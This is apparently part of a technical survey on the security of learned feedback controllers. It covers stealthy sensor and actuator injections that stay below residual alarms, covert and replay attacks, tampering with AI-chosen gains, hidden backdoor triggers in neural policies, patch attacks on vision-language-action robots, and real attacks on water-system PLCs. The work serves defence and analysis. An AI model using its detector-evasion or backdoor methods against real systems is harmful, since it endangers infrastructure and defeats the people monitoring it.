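The residual's total energy is only 1/4, but the output grows without limit. Scaling the injection down by a factor of 100 reduces the residual energy by a factor of 10,000 and delays the growth by less than 5 time units, so a small enough injection can stay below any positive alarm threshold and still cause unbounded growth.

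The L2 bound still holds. The gain of 1/(s + 2) is 1/2, so the output energy can be at most a quarter of the injected energy. By t = 5 the attacker has injected about 11,000 units of energy, and the output energy is about 1,220, or one ninth of that. The ratio stays near one ninth from then on. The bound is of little use here because the attacker can keep injecting more energy.

The factor s − 1 is zero at s = 1, so the growing part of e^t never reaches the residual. Engineers call such a value of s a zero of the path from injection to residual. The zero is unstable if the corresponding signal does not decay. A zero-dynamics attack exploits a zero of this path. Teixeira and colleagues proved that the output-to-output gain of a linear loop is infinite exactly when the residual path has an unstable zero that the attacker can excite from rest and that the output path does not share.

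Even a slight mismatch can violate the requirement that the output path share the zero. In a two-state, discrete-time example, the attacker injects 1, then −1, then nothing. This starts a motion that doubles at every step and never appears in the residual. The gain is 4 if the motion is also absent from the output, but infinite if the output contains any trace of it.

The two equations above also describe a sensor attack on the example loop with π(y) = 3y. In that loop, x = −3z, the observer's prediction stays at zero, and the residual equals the received measurement. The false signal cancels almost all of the deviation in the measurement, so the controller does almost nothing and the unstable plant diverges.

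A different policy would not help. Suppose π(y) is any policy between 2y and 4y, and the attacker chooses v so that the controller receives y = εe^(−2t). The commands are then at least 2εe^(−2t) in size, and the plant amplifies their effect until

|x(T)| ≥ (2ε/3)(e^T − e^(−2T))

The residual energy stays below 0.6ε². Training cannot remove this weakness, because the plant is unstable and the controller receives no uncorrupted measurements. As a remedy, Anand and colleagues describe a second controller at the plant, out of the attacker's reach, that keeps the plant stable while the networked controller handles performance.

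An attacker who computes the injection in advance needs an accurate model. Teixeira and colleagues found that even an arbitrarily small model error can make the damage finite, unless all the plants the attacker considers possible share the same zero. But finite damage can still be large. If the example plant really grows at rate 1.1 and the attacker injects εe^t believing the rate is 1, the residual contains a growing term of about 0.034εe^t, which is certain to trigger an alarm eventually. By then x is about 30 times as large as the residual, and its energy is about 900 times the residual energy. An attacker who can read the true measurement during the attack can avoid this error.

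### Limiting the attack's energy as well

If the gain is infinite, a designer has nothing to minimise. Anand and colleagues review two amended versions of the gain. *Risk Assessment of Stealthy Attacks on Uncertain Control Systems* (2021) uses one that requires the state to return to zero in the end. Unstable zeros then matter only if they lie on the boundary between growth and decay.

The other version keeps the alarm threshold, δ, and adds a limit E on the injected energy. The dissipation inequality becomes

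V' ≤ λ|r|² + ψ|v|² − |z|²

for some non-negative weights λ and ψ. Integrating from rest with V ≥ 0 gives

output energy ≤ λδ + ψE

Every valid choice of V, λ and ψ gives a bound, and the dual problem is to find the smallest one. The weights penalize the attacker's use of its two limited resources. For linear loops, the dual problem is again a semidefinite program.

A finite L2 gain guarantees that the search succeeds, because setting λ = 0 and ψ = γ² reduces the condition to the ordinary dissipation inequality, which limits the output energy to at most γ²E. Every stable linear loop has a finite L2 gain, so closed-loop stability is enough to keep this bound finite, whatever the loop's zeros. Taking the alarm into account can lower the bound but never raise it.

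In the two equations above, let E = 100 and δ = 1. The L2 gain alone bounds the output energy by 25. But z = (v − r)/3, so the norm of z is at most (10 + 1)/3 and its energy is at most about 13.4. An attacker who injects a growing exponential until the allowed energy is used up produces an output energy of about 11.1, so the improved bound is nearly tight.

Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2025), in *Security Metrics for Uncertain Interconnected Systems under Stealthy Data Injection Attacks*, prove the dual form under a further condition, that the state returns to zero and the residual stays within its limit for all time. V may then take negative values. In the same example, this reduces the worst output energy from at least 11.1 to 1. The stricter definition excludes the exponential injection because, when the injection stops, the hidden deviation suddenly appears in the measurements and adds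 about 50 to the residual energy, far above the threshold. However, the alarm would sound only after the damage was done. The definition therefore suits an attacker who must never be discovered, but a defender facing one who only needs to stay hidden until a tank overflows should require V ≥ 0.

The defender also has to justify the energy limit, perhaps by deriving it from the largest false value a data field can hold and the longest time before someone inspects the plant. The infinite-horizon versions leave out noise because, over infinite time, noise has infinite energy and would set off any alarm based on total energy.

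Nguyen and colleagues mainly study a loop in which the defender can model only one part. They replace the other part with a bound on its L2 gain and prove that the resulting figure is never below the true worst case. Their theorem assumes that the unmodelled part is linear, but the bound on the output energy uses only its gain, so the same calculation should work for a neural network with a proved gain bound. The bound would be loose for the same reasons as the small-gain theorem.

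*Bilateral Cognitive Security Games in Networked Control Systems under Stealthy Injection Attacks* (Nguyen, Zhu and Teixeira, 2025) uses the energy-limited gain to decide where to put sensors. A defender chooses which nodes of a network to monitor, an attacker chooses which to corrupt, and the gain is the game's payoff.

### Seven water tanks

Anand and colleagues simulate a stealthy attack on seven connected water tanks. The operator wants to keep tank 6 at a set level but measures only tank 1. A proportional controller adjusts the supply to tanks 1 and 2, which feed the others. An alarm sounds when the L2 norm of the deviation in tank 1 exceeds 1.

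The attacker adds a repeating pattern of 1, −0.2 and −1.4 and a small sine wave to the supply command. The alarm does not go off while the error in tank 6 becomes large.

With the published parameters, the pattern averages −0.2, so the attack is in effect a slight, steady cut in the supply. Feedback limits the average loss in tank 1 to about 0.15 units. Tank 6 has no feedback of its own and keeps 99.9% of any deviation from one step to the next, so its losses accumulate. According to the equations, tank 6 is about 3 units off its target after 50 steps, while tank 1 has never been off by more than about 0.25. The norm for tank 1 reaches the threshold at about that point, so the attack cannot go on much longer.

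These tanks have no unstable zero, so the output-to-output gain is finite, but it is still very large. A slow enough injection moves the level of tank 6 by about 430 units for every unit it moves the level of tank 1, an energy ratio of about 186,000. If the alarm also monitored the level of tank 6, the ratio would be at most 1.

Murguia and colleagues address limits that must hold at every instant by computing an ellipsoid that contains every state a stealthy sensor attack can reach. They measure its volume or its distance from the dangerous states, and can also redesign the controller and detector to shrink the ellipsoid. The designer must also require good performance when there is no attack. Otherwise, for a stable plant, the best design is to switch the feedback off, because sensor attacks then have no effect on the plant.

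### Attacks on sensors and actuators together

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) classifies attackers by what they know about the system, which data they can read and which channels they can alter. A covert attack requires extensive knowledge of the system and access to both the actuators and the sensors. The attacker injects a signal at the actuators, uses a model of the plant to compute its effect on the measurements, and subtracts that effect at the sensors. The controller and the detector then receive the same measurements they would have received without an attack.

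An attacker with a perfect model can carry out a covert attack that is provably undetectable and can do unlimited damage. The L2 bound still holds, because both of the attacker's signals are injections. In the example loop, the sensor signal has to cancel the deviation exactly, so hiding a deviation takes as much injected energy as the deviation contains. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010, worked in a broadly similar way. Sui and colleagues recount that it replaced centrifuge measurements with normal-looking data while driving the machines to destruction.

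Sui and colleagues also prove that if any nonzero injection into a linear loop leaves the residual at exactly zero, an attacker can drive the state to infinity while keeping the residual at zero. The attacker does this by adding up delayed and ever larger copies of that injection.

Defenders try to counter covert attacks by making the attacker's model wrong or by finding data the attacker has not altered. In multiplicative watermarking, which Anand and colleagues describe, a filter scrambles the measurements before they enter the network and an inverse filter restores them at the controller. This does not degrade performance in normal operation. An attacker who does not know the filter subtracts the wrong signal, and the error appears in the residual. The defender can switch filters occasionally to make them harder to learn.

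*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector does better with an input residual, which is the difference between the command and the one the control law should have produced. In the example loop with π(y) = 3y, a device at the plant could compute −3x from the true measurement and compare it with the command that arrives. Under a sensor attack that command is −3(x + v), so the difference is −3v, which reveals the attack. The device has to read the sensor before the attacker can alter the reading.

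### What carries over to learned controllers

Nearly all of these results assume a linear plant and a linear controller. Anand and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field lacked ways to measure the security of nonlinear systems against stealthy attacks. Seifullaev and Teixeira (2025) partly addressed this in *Impact analysis of hidden faults in nonlinear control systems using output-to-output gain*. They allow any nonlinear components that satisfy quadratic constraints and add those constraints to the semidefinite program, as the certificates for neural networks do.

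The example is a three-state plant with two sensors. The attacker adds a signal to one sensor and tampers with the other so that it reports x₁ − 0.5 sin x₁ instead of x₁. Without the tampering, the output-to-output gain is 2.007, and a computed signal reaches 1.79. With the tampering, the same signal reaches 5.4. The proved upper bound is 19.1, but it covers every distortion that keeps the reading between 0.5 and about 1.11 times the true value, so part of the gap between 5.4 and 19.1 may come from distortions worse than the one tested.

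The controller in that example is linear, but tanh and ReLU neurons satisfy constraints of the same kind, so the method should extend to a trained network. It would be as loose as an ordinary gain certificate and have the same limits on network size. The calculation with V = 2x̂² above is a small example of this extension, since it holds for every policy between 2y and 4y.

The Youla-REN structure of Barbara and colleagues allows a more direct argument because the learned part's only input is the residual. With an exact observer, the learned part cannot influence the residual, so the linear theory describes exactly which injections are stealthy. If the learned part has gain g and an attacker keeps the residual energy below δ, the learned part's output has norm at most g√δ. In the example loop with the base controller −2y, this output adds at most g√δ to the norm of x, beyond the attack's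 effect on the base loop.

Many learned policies come from a simulator or recorded data, and the defender may have no model accurate enough for an observer. A detector would then also have to learn normal behaviour from data, which is harder if nobody can be sure the data is free of attacks. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) partly addresses this problem for nonlinear plants. It runs a neural network beside the loop to estimate the attack signal, and updating the network's weights does not require an accurate model. The method works with any controller that has a suitable Lyapunov function, which a certified policy may already have. But it still needs a nominal model of the plant to combine with the network.

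## Attacks that do not fit the injected-signal model

Any false measurement equals the true one plus an error, so every attack on a signal can be written as an injection. The gain bound is useful only if something limits that injection, such as its energy, its peak amplitude or how strongly it responds to the state. Many attacks on deployed controllers have no such limit, and others change the controller itself without adding a signal.

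### Replayed and blocked signals

In a replay attack, the attacker records measurements during normal operation and later sends them in place of the live data. Suppose the recording was made while the state of the example loop was zero. The controller then receives 0 whatever the plant does, which is equivalent to the injection v = −x. This injection has gain 1, but the certificate guarantees stability only for reacting sensor injections with gain below 1/γ = 1/2. The policy sends no command, so the plant follows x' = x, and a deviation of 0.001 grows to 1 in 6.9 time units.

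The sensor gain of 2 still holds, but it doesn't limit x here. Since v and x have the same energy, the gain guarantees only that the energy of x is at most four times itself, which is true however large x is.

Teixeira and colleagues point out that recording and replaying the data requires no model of the plant, although an attacker who replays only some sensors must keep the damage from showing in the others. The residual may not reveal the replay. In the observer from the previous section, a measurement and command of zero give x̂' = −2x̂, so the prediction settles at zero and the residual vanishes. If the recording contains noise, the effect of the observer's initial state soon dies out, and the observer reproduces the recorded residuals, including the noise. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) studies whether residuals are enough to detect replay in nonlinear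 systems, assuming that the observer has reached a steady state before the attack.

For an unstable plant, no certificate can cover a replay of zeros, because the sensor gain is always at least 1. A stable plant is different. Take x' = −x + u + d with π(y) = 2y. The closed loop has a command gain of 1/3 and a sensor gain of 2/3, so it tolerates reacting sensor injections with gain up to 3/2, and v = −x is within the margin. The two gains together give

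‖x‖ ≤ ⅓‖d‖ + ⅔‖x‖, and hence ‖x‖ ≤ ‖d‖

This equals the gain of the plant without a controller. The loop stays stable, but the attack has removed all the protection that feedback provided.

To harm a stable plant, the attacker therefore has to do something else as well, usually at the actuator. *Replay Attack Detection Based on Parity Space Method for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes an attack in which replayed data opens the control loop and a malicious command does the damage. *Stealthy Cyber-Attacks on Vehicle Lateral Dynamics* (2026) describes the same combination for a car's steering. *Exploring the consequences of cyber attacks on Powertrain Cyber Physical Systems* (2022) found that the real engine speed in a simulated powertrain rose after the attack began, while the overwritten sensor value kept the controller from reacting.

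A denial-of-service attack blocks signals instead of replacing them. Its effect depends on what the receiving device does when nothing arrives. If the controller substitutes zero for a missing measurement, the equivalent injection is again v = −x. If the actuator substitutes zero for a missing command, the equivalent injection is d = π(x), which is at least twice the state and exceeds the margin of 1 for commands.

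A limit on how long the outages last is more useful here than a limit on energy. The deviation x grows as e^t during an outage and decays at least as fast as e^(−t) between outages, so it shrinks in the long run if outages take up less than half the time. A policy of slope 4 gives a decay of e^(−3t), so outages can take up almost three quarters of the time.

The actuator could also repeat the last command it received. If x = 1 when the outage starts and π(y) = 2y, the command stays at −2 and the state follows x = 2 − e^t. The state reaches zero after 0.69 time units, but after 1.10 it is at −1 and moving further from zero. For a short outage, repeating the command is better than substituting zero, but it is eventually just as bad. *On the performance analysis of resilient networked control systems under replay attacks* (2013) studies an attacker who deliberately resends old commands. A time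 stamp on each command exposes this attack if the attacker cannot forge the stamp. Cryptography can prevent forgery, but Anand and colleagues note that it can add delays, which may destabilise a loop.

The certificate does cover short delays. If the measurement arrives τ time units late, the equivalent injection is v(t) = x(t − τ) − x(t). The state cannot change much in a short time, so ‖v‖ ≤ τ‖x'‖. For a policy between 2y and 4y, x' is at most 3|x| + 4|v| in size, and therefore

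‖v‖ ≤ 3τ‖x‖ / (1 − 4τ)

The factor multiplying ‖x‖ is below the margin of 1/2 as long as the delay τ stays below 0.1, even if the attacker keeps varying it. For the policy π(y) = 2y, the same argument allows delays up to 0.25, while the loop tolerates a constant delay of up to 0.60.

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, compared several of these attacks on small cars that follow a road using a camera and a neural network. Delaying or dropping camera frames slowed the system but changed the steering little. The steering changed a great deal when the attack overrode the steering messages, which hardly affected computing time. The cars drove at only 1 to 2 metres per second, so a car would travel 10 to 20 centimetres during a 0.1-second delay. At 30 metres per second it would travel 3 metres, and the delay would probably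 affect the steering much more.

### Altered parameters

An attacker who can write to the controller's memory can destabilize the loop without sending any signal. Suppose π(y) = 2y and the attacker lowers the slope to 0.5. The loop becomes x' = 0.5x, so every deviation doubles in 1.4 time units with no injected energy.

One can still express the change as a reacting injection, d = 1.5x, whose gain exceeds the margin of 1. If the attacker had lowered the slope only to 1.5, the equivalent injection would be d = 0.5x, which the certificate covers, as it covered a modelling error of the same size. A gain certificate therefore covers small changes in the policy, such as rounding errors in its weights, but it cannot protect against an attacker who is free to choose the weights.

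Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Stable but Unsafe*, study a newer way to produce the same result. In some recent designs, an AI agent adjusts a conventional controller while it runs, for example by choosing the feedback gains that multiply each part of the state. An attacker could alter these gains on their way to the controller, or corrupt the agent so that it chooses bad ones. Eslami and Yu assume that both the agent and the controller reject any gains that would make the loop unstable, and ask how much harm is still possible.

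A loop can be stable and still amplify a deviation enormously before it decays. This requires at least two states. For example, in

x₁' = −x₁ + 100x₂,  x₂' = −x₂

both decay rates are 1, so a stability check finds nothing wrong. But if x₂ starts at 1 and x₁ at 0, then x₁ = 100te^(−t), which peaks at 36.8.

Eslami and Yu found a much larger effect in a standard four-state model of a vehicle's sideways, turning and rolling motion. They tried 1,000 random changes to the feedback gains and kept the most harmful one that passed the stability check. The loop's spectral radius, which must be below 1 for stability, rose only from 0.854 to 0.908. The largest temporary amplification of a deviation rose about 80-fold, from 3.07 to 244.3, and peaked one second after the change. This figure combines speeds, angles and distances in one norm, so it doesn't mean that the car moves 244 times as far sideways.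 The model is also linear, and a real car would reach its steering limit first, but neither of these limitations makes the loop safe.

A residual alarm cannot detect this attack when the observer receives the same command as the plant. The command cancels in the error equation, as it did for the Youla-REN, so the residual does not depend on the feedback gains. Authenticating the messages would stop an attacker who alters them in transit, but not one who has corrupted the agent. Eslami and Yu therefore suggest checking the amplification whenever the agent proposes new gains.

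A check on the L2 gain would also work if the injection can push every part of the state. A one-step injection of energy 1 would then put the vehicle model into its worst starting state, and a second later the state would have a norm of 244. The output energy would be at least 244², so the L2 gain is at least 244. In the two-state example, the gain from an injection at x₂ to x₁ is 100. A controller that recomputed its certificate before accepting new parameters, and rejected any with too large a γ, would reject the parameters in both examples. This computation is fast for linear feedback but may be slow for a neural network whose weights change while it runs.

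Slow changes are harder to judge. In another test, Eslami and Yu let the gains drift slightly once per second, and the loop became unstable after 138 updates, whereas their lower bound guaranteed only 2 safe updates.

### Hidden triggers

An attacker can also interfere before deployment by supplying training data or a trained network that contains a hidden trigger, often called a backdoor. The policy behaves normally until it receives a particular input, then does what the attacker wants.

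Suppose a policy follows π(y) = 3y everywhere except between y = 0.500 and y = 0.501, where it outputs 0. A thousand random test measurements between −1 and 1 would miss this gap about 61% of the time. An attacker who can hold the measurement inside the gap switches the controller off.

A proof that π(y) lies between 2y and 4y for every y rules out such a gap, so verification fails if the policy contains one. If verification succeeds, any trigger in the network can only move the output between 2y and 4y, which the gain bounds already allow for. The defender does not need to know what the trigger is, or whether there is one. For a policy with memory, the proof also has to cover the internal state, since a trigger could be a sequence of harmless-looking measurements.

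This protection depends on three conditions. The controller must run the certified weights, which the defender can check by comparing cryptographic hashes of the two files. The software that runs the weights must compute the same function that was certified. The proof must also cover the trigger. For example, a certificate for states between −1 and 1 does not constrain the policy's response to a false measurement of 5. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the world, states that every stability claim needs a stated domain and assumptions, and that calling a neural controller "unconditionally stable" because it has a learned certificate is too broad.

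### Cameras and false positions

The policy in the example loop receives a measurement of x itself, but a robot with a camera first has to estimate x from an image, usually with another neural network. An attacker who changes the image controls v only indirectly, through the resulting error in the estimate.

An attacker could change every pixel of an 84 by 84 greyscale image by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Nobody would notice the change, which has an L2 norm of 84/255, or about 0.33. But a perception network with a Lipschitz constant of 10 could turn it into an estimation error of 3.3, and an ordinary network in the Pong experiments had a sensitivity in the hundreds.

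A certificate from state to command does not cover this because it starts after the perception network. The bound ‖x‖ ≤ 2‖v‖ still holds, but it does not limit v. With a proved Lipschitz bound of 10 for the perception network, the gain from the image to the state would be at most 2 × 10 = 20. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales such bounds to image classifiers with billions of parameters, though only for single images and not inside a control loop.

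Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, took another approach to limiting v. They treat the perception network as a noisy sensor whose error is small near its training data and grows at a limited rate further away. In the example loop, suppose the training images all come from x = 0 and the error satisfies |v| ≤ ε + S|x|. The peak gain from v to x is at most 2, so

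|x| ≤ 2(ε + S|x|), and hence |x| ≤ 2ε / (1 − 2S)

provided that S is below 1/2. With ε = 0.01 and S = 0.25, the state never exceeds 0.04. The reasoning looks circular, since the error is small only near the training data and the state stays there only if the error is small, but the condition on S makes it valid.

Dean and colleagues estimate S from densely sampled images, assuming smoothness and, in their main analysis, that the state alone determines the image. Their guarantee therefore allows for mistakes by the perception network, but not for an attacker who changes the relation between state and image by putting a sticker on the road. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) also models the error as a function of the state, and allows for errors that are "wildly biased" and unlike textbook sensor noise. Its method trains a controller together with a safety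 certificate, but can fail to find a certificate when the uncertainty is too large.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do limit the attack on the image itself, and in a form close to an energy bound. The attacker has a budget B for the L2 norm of all changes during an episode, can spend it at any time, and can react to everything that has happened so far. The defence adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every observation. If the agent succeeds with probability p without an attack, it still succeeds with probability at least

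Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.99 and B = σ, this is 0.91. In Pong and in a cart-pole task, the guaranteed performance of the defended agents was better than the actual performance of undefended ones under attack.

The certificate limits the loss of reward, not the L2 gain, and it weakens as the episode gets longer. A change of norm 0.33 in each of 100 frames has a total norm of 3.3. To keep B/σ at 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of 3.3, which would obscure an image whose pixels range from 0 to 1. Kumar and colleagues computed certificates for a version of Pong that ends after the first point, roughly 100 steps, and report that the certificates do not extend to a full game.

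#### Physical patches

Attackers who cannot reach the camera's data can still change the scene in front of it. A change that turns a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white has an L2 norm of 10, thirty times that of the invisible change above, but it may take only a printed poster. The invisible change alters every pixel slightly, which requires access to the image data. The L2 norm is therefore a poor measure of how hard an attack is to carry out.

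It is also a poor measure of harm. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested attacks on neural networks that plan a car's path. Directly changing the pixels of each frame led to collisions in 38.4% of cases, compared with 13.6% for a single physical patch, which has to work from many viewpoints. A patch with a random pattern had no systematic effect. Nguyen, Lee and Husain cite earlier work showing that even attacks that make a perception network miss more than 70% of objects can fail to affect the vehicle when tested in a full driving system with tracking, planning and control.

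Other attacks work through the whole control loop. *AD²* (2026) reports that disturbing only some of a camera's frames significantly degraded driving in a simulator. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a car in front of the victim displays patches that adapt to the victim's movements, guiding it towards a destination the attacker chose while both cars obey traffic rules. This is a reacting injection, but an output made up of lane position and speed errors might stay small throughout, so the gain bound could hold comfortably even as the car drives to the wrong place.

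#### False positions

Spoofed satellite navigation fits the injected-signal model well, because the receiver reports the true position plus an offset v. If a vehicle's velocity equals its command, x' = u, and the controller sets u = −2(x + v), the gain from v to x is 1. A constant offset of 100 metres then moves the vehicle 100 metres off course in the opposite direction, so the bound holds with no slack.

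A finite L2 gain offers little protection against position spoofing, because the controller is designed to follow its position signal and the attacker chooses the offset v. A defender needs an independent way to limit v, such as checking the position signal against wheel speeds or inertial sensors. An adversarial patch may alter only a limited number of pixels, but how much the perception network amplifies the change is unknown.

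### Large robot models

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. As of late 2026, no VLA model appears to have an L2 gain certificate. The largest networks described earlier with a certified incremental gain have about 12.5 million weights, while OpenVLA, a common research model, has 7 billion. Besides handling a network of that size, a gain certificate would need equations for how the scene produces the images and for what happens when the robot touches an object.

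Most work on VLA models measures robustness by testing. *RobustVLA* (2025) tested several models under 17 kinds of disturbance and found that disturbances to the actions were the most damaging. Existing methods for making models robust to visual changes did not help with other kinds of disturbance. The paper's own training method raised success rates in simulation by 10 to 13 percentage points but provides no guarantee.

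Another kind of certificate has started to appear. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) sort a model's possible outputs into a few classes, such as the commands of a service robot, and prove that small input changes cannot alter the class. Their method, randomized smoothing, evaluates the model on many noisy copies of the input. According to *LipNeXt*, this usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of evaluations per image, though Seferis and colleagues find that a hundredth or a thousandth as many can be enough.

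Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, certify the continuous movements of VLA models against patches. The attacker may put anything inside a square region of limited size and may move it between steps. The defence covers parts of the image with masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is:

1. Cover the image with one mask and compute the robot's next movements.
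2. Add each of the other masks in turn and compute the movements again.
3. If every result is close to the first one, carry out the first one and mark it as certified. Otherwise, start again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must have hidden the patch. The robot's movements therefore differ from what the model would have chosen without the attack by no more than a tolerance set from recorded attack-free runs. The proof does not depend on what the patch looks like, so unlike an L2 bound it covers arbitrarily large changes in a small area, but it does not cover a change of 1/255 across the whole image.

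In the table, "completed" is the share of runs in which the defended robot finished its task under a patch attack, and "certified" is the share in which it finished and every step passed the check.

| Model | Setting | Completed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | Simulation | 94% | 83% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Simulation | 94% | 94% |
| π₀ | Simulation | 84% | 62% |
| π₀.₅ | Simulation | 91% | 77% |
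| π₀.₅ | Real robot arm | 60% | 30% |

Without the defence, the real arm completed 90% of its tasks when it was not attacked and 40% under attack, though these are rough figures from ten trials each. The defence also requires a lot of computation. With 64 masks, a certified decision takes at least 65 evaluations of the model and at worst about 64 × 65 = 4,160. The number is usually well below the worst case because the method abandons a first mask as soon as one second mask gives too different a result.

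CertVLA certifies that the actions are consistent, which does not establish that the robot is safe. Its guarantee of completing a task also assumes that any run with sufficiently consistent actions succeeds. A gain bound could help replace that assumption. The remaining deviation in each movement is an injection of bounded amplitude at the command, so a bound on the arm's peak gain under the masked model would limit how far the arm strays. Proving that bound for a 7-billion-parameter model runs into the obstacles above.

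### Documented attacks

The best-documented recent attacks on physical control systems targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that operate pumps, valves and motors. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and other US agencies, describes attacks on water, energy and local government systems since at least March 2026. The attackers modified or deleted parts of the control programs and falsified the values on operators' screens. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site, the new program kept the normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

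None of this is an added signal of the kind a gain certificate covers. The attackers changed the controller, as in the example where the slope falls from 2 to 0.5, and then hid the consequences from the people who might have intervened. An earlier campaign by a related group, which began in November 2023, compromised at least 75 devices and replaced their programs. These controllers run conventional logic, not neural networks, but a learned policy stored in such a device would be no harder to replace. Among other measures, the agencies recommend setting the physical switch on certain controllers to "run", which helps ensure that the certified program is the one running.

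The attacks increased over the summer. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* gives the agency's count of internet-connected systems targeted that month and describes the attribution as uncertain. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation. On 30 November, the security research group Unit 42 published an analysis of the Iran-linked group CyberAv3ngers, which ThreatRoundup summarises in *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). Unit 42 found that the group had spent 18 months preparing to rewrite control programs and falsify operators' readings. The group used manufacturers' engineering software, so its traffic looked like that of an ordinary engineer.

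Stuxnet, described earlier, is closer to the injected-signal model. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) bases its replay attack model on Stuxnet and writes the false measurements as an added signal. Like v = −x, that signal has no energy limit that a defender could have relied on.

For vehicles and drones, the clearest cases are demonstrations by researchers. In 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys made a hovering helicopter drone descend by sending it false GPS signals, which act as a signal added to its position measurement. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep's brakes and transmission through its mobile connection. They rewrote the software on one of its chips and sent their own commands, so a bound on the energy of an added signal would not have covered the attack.
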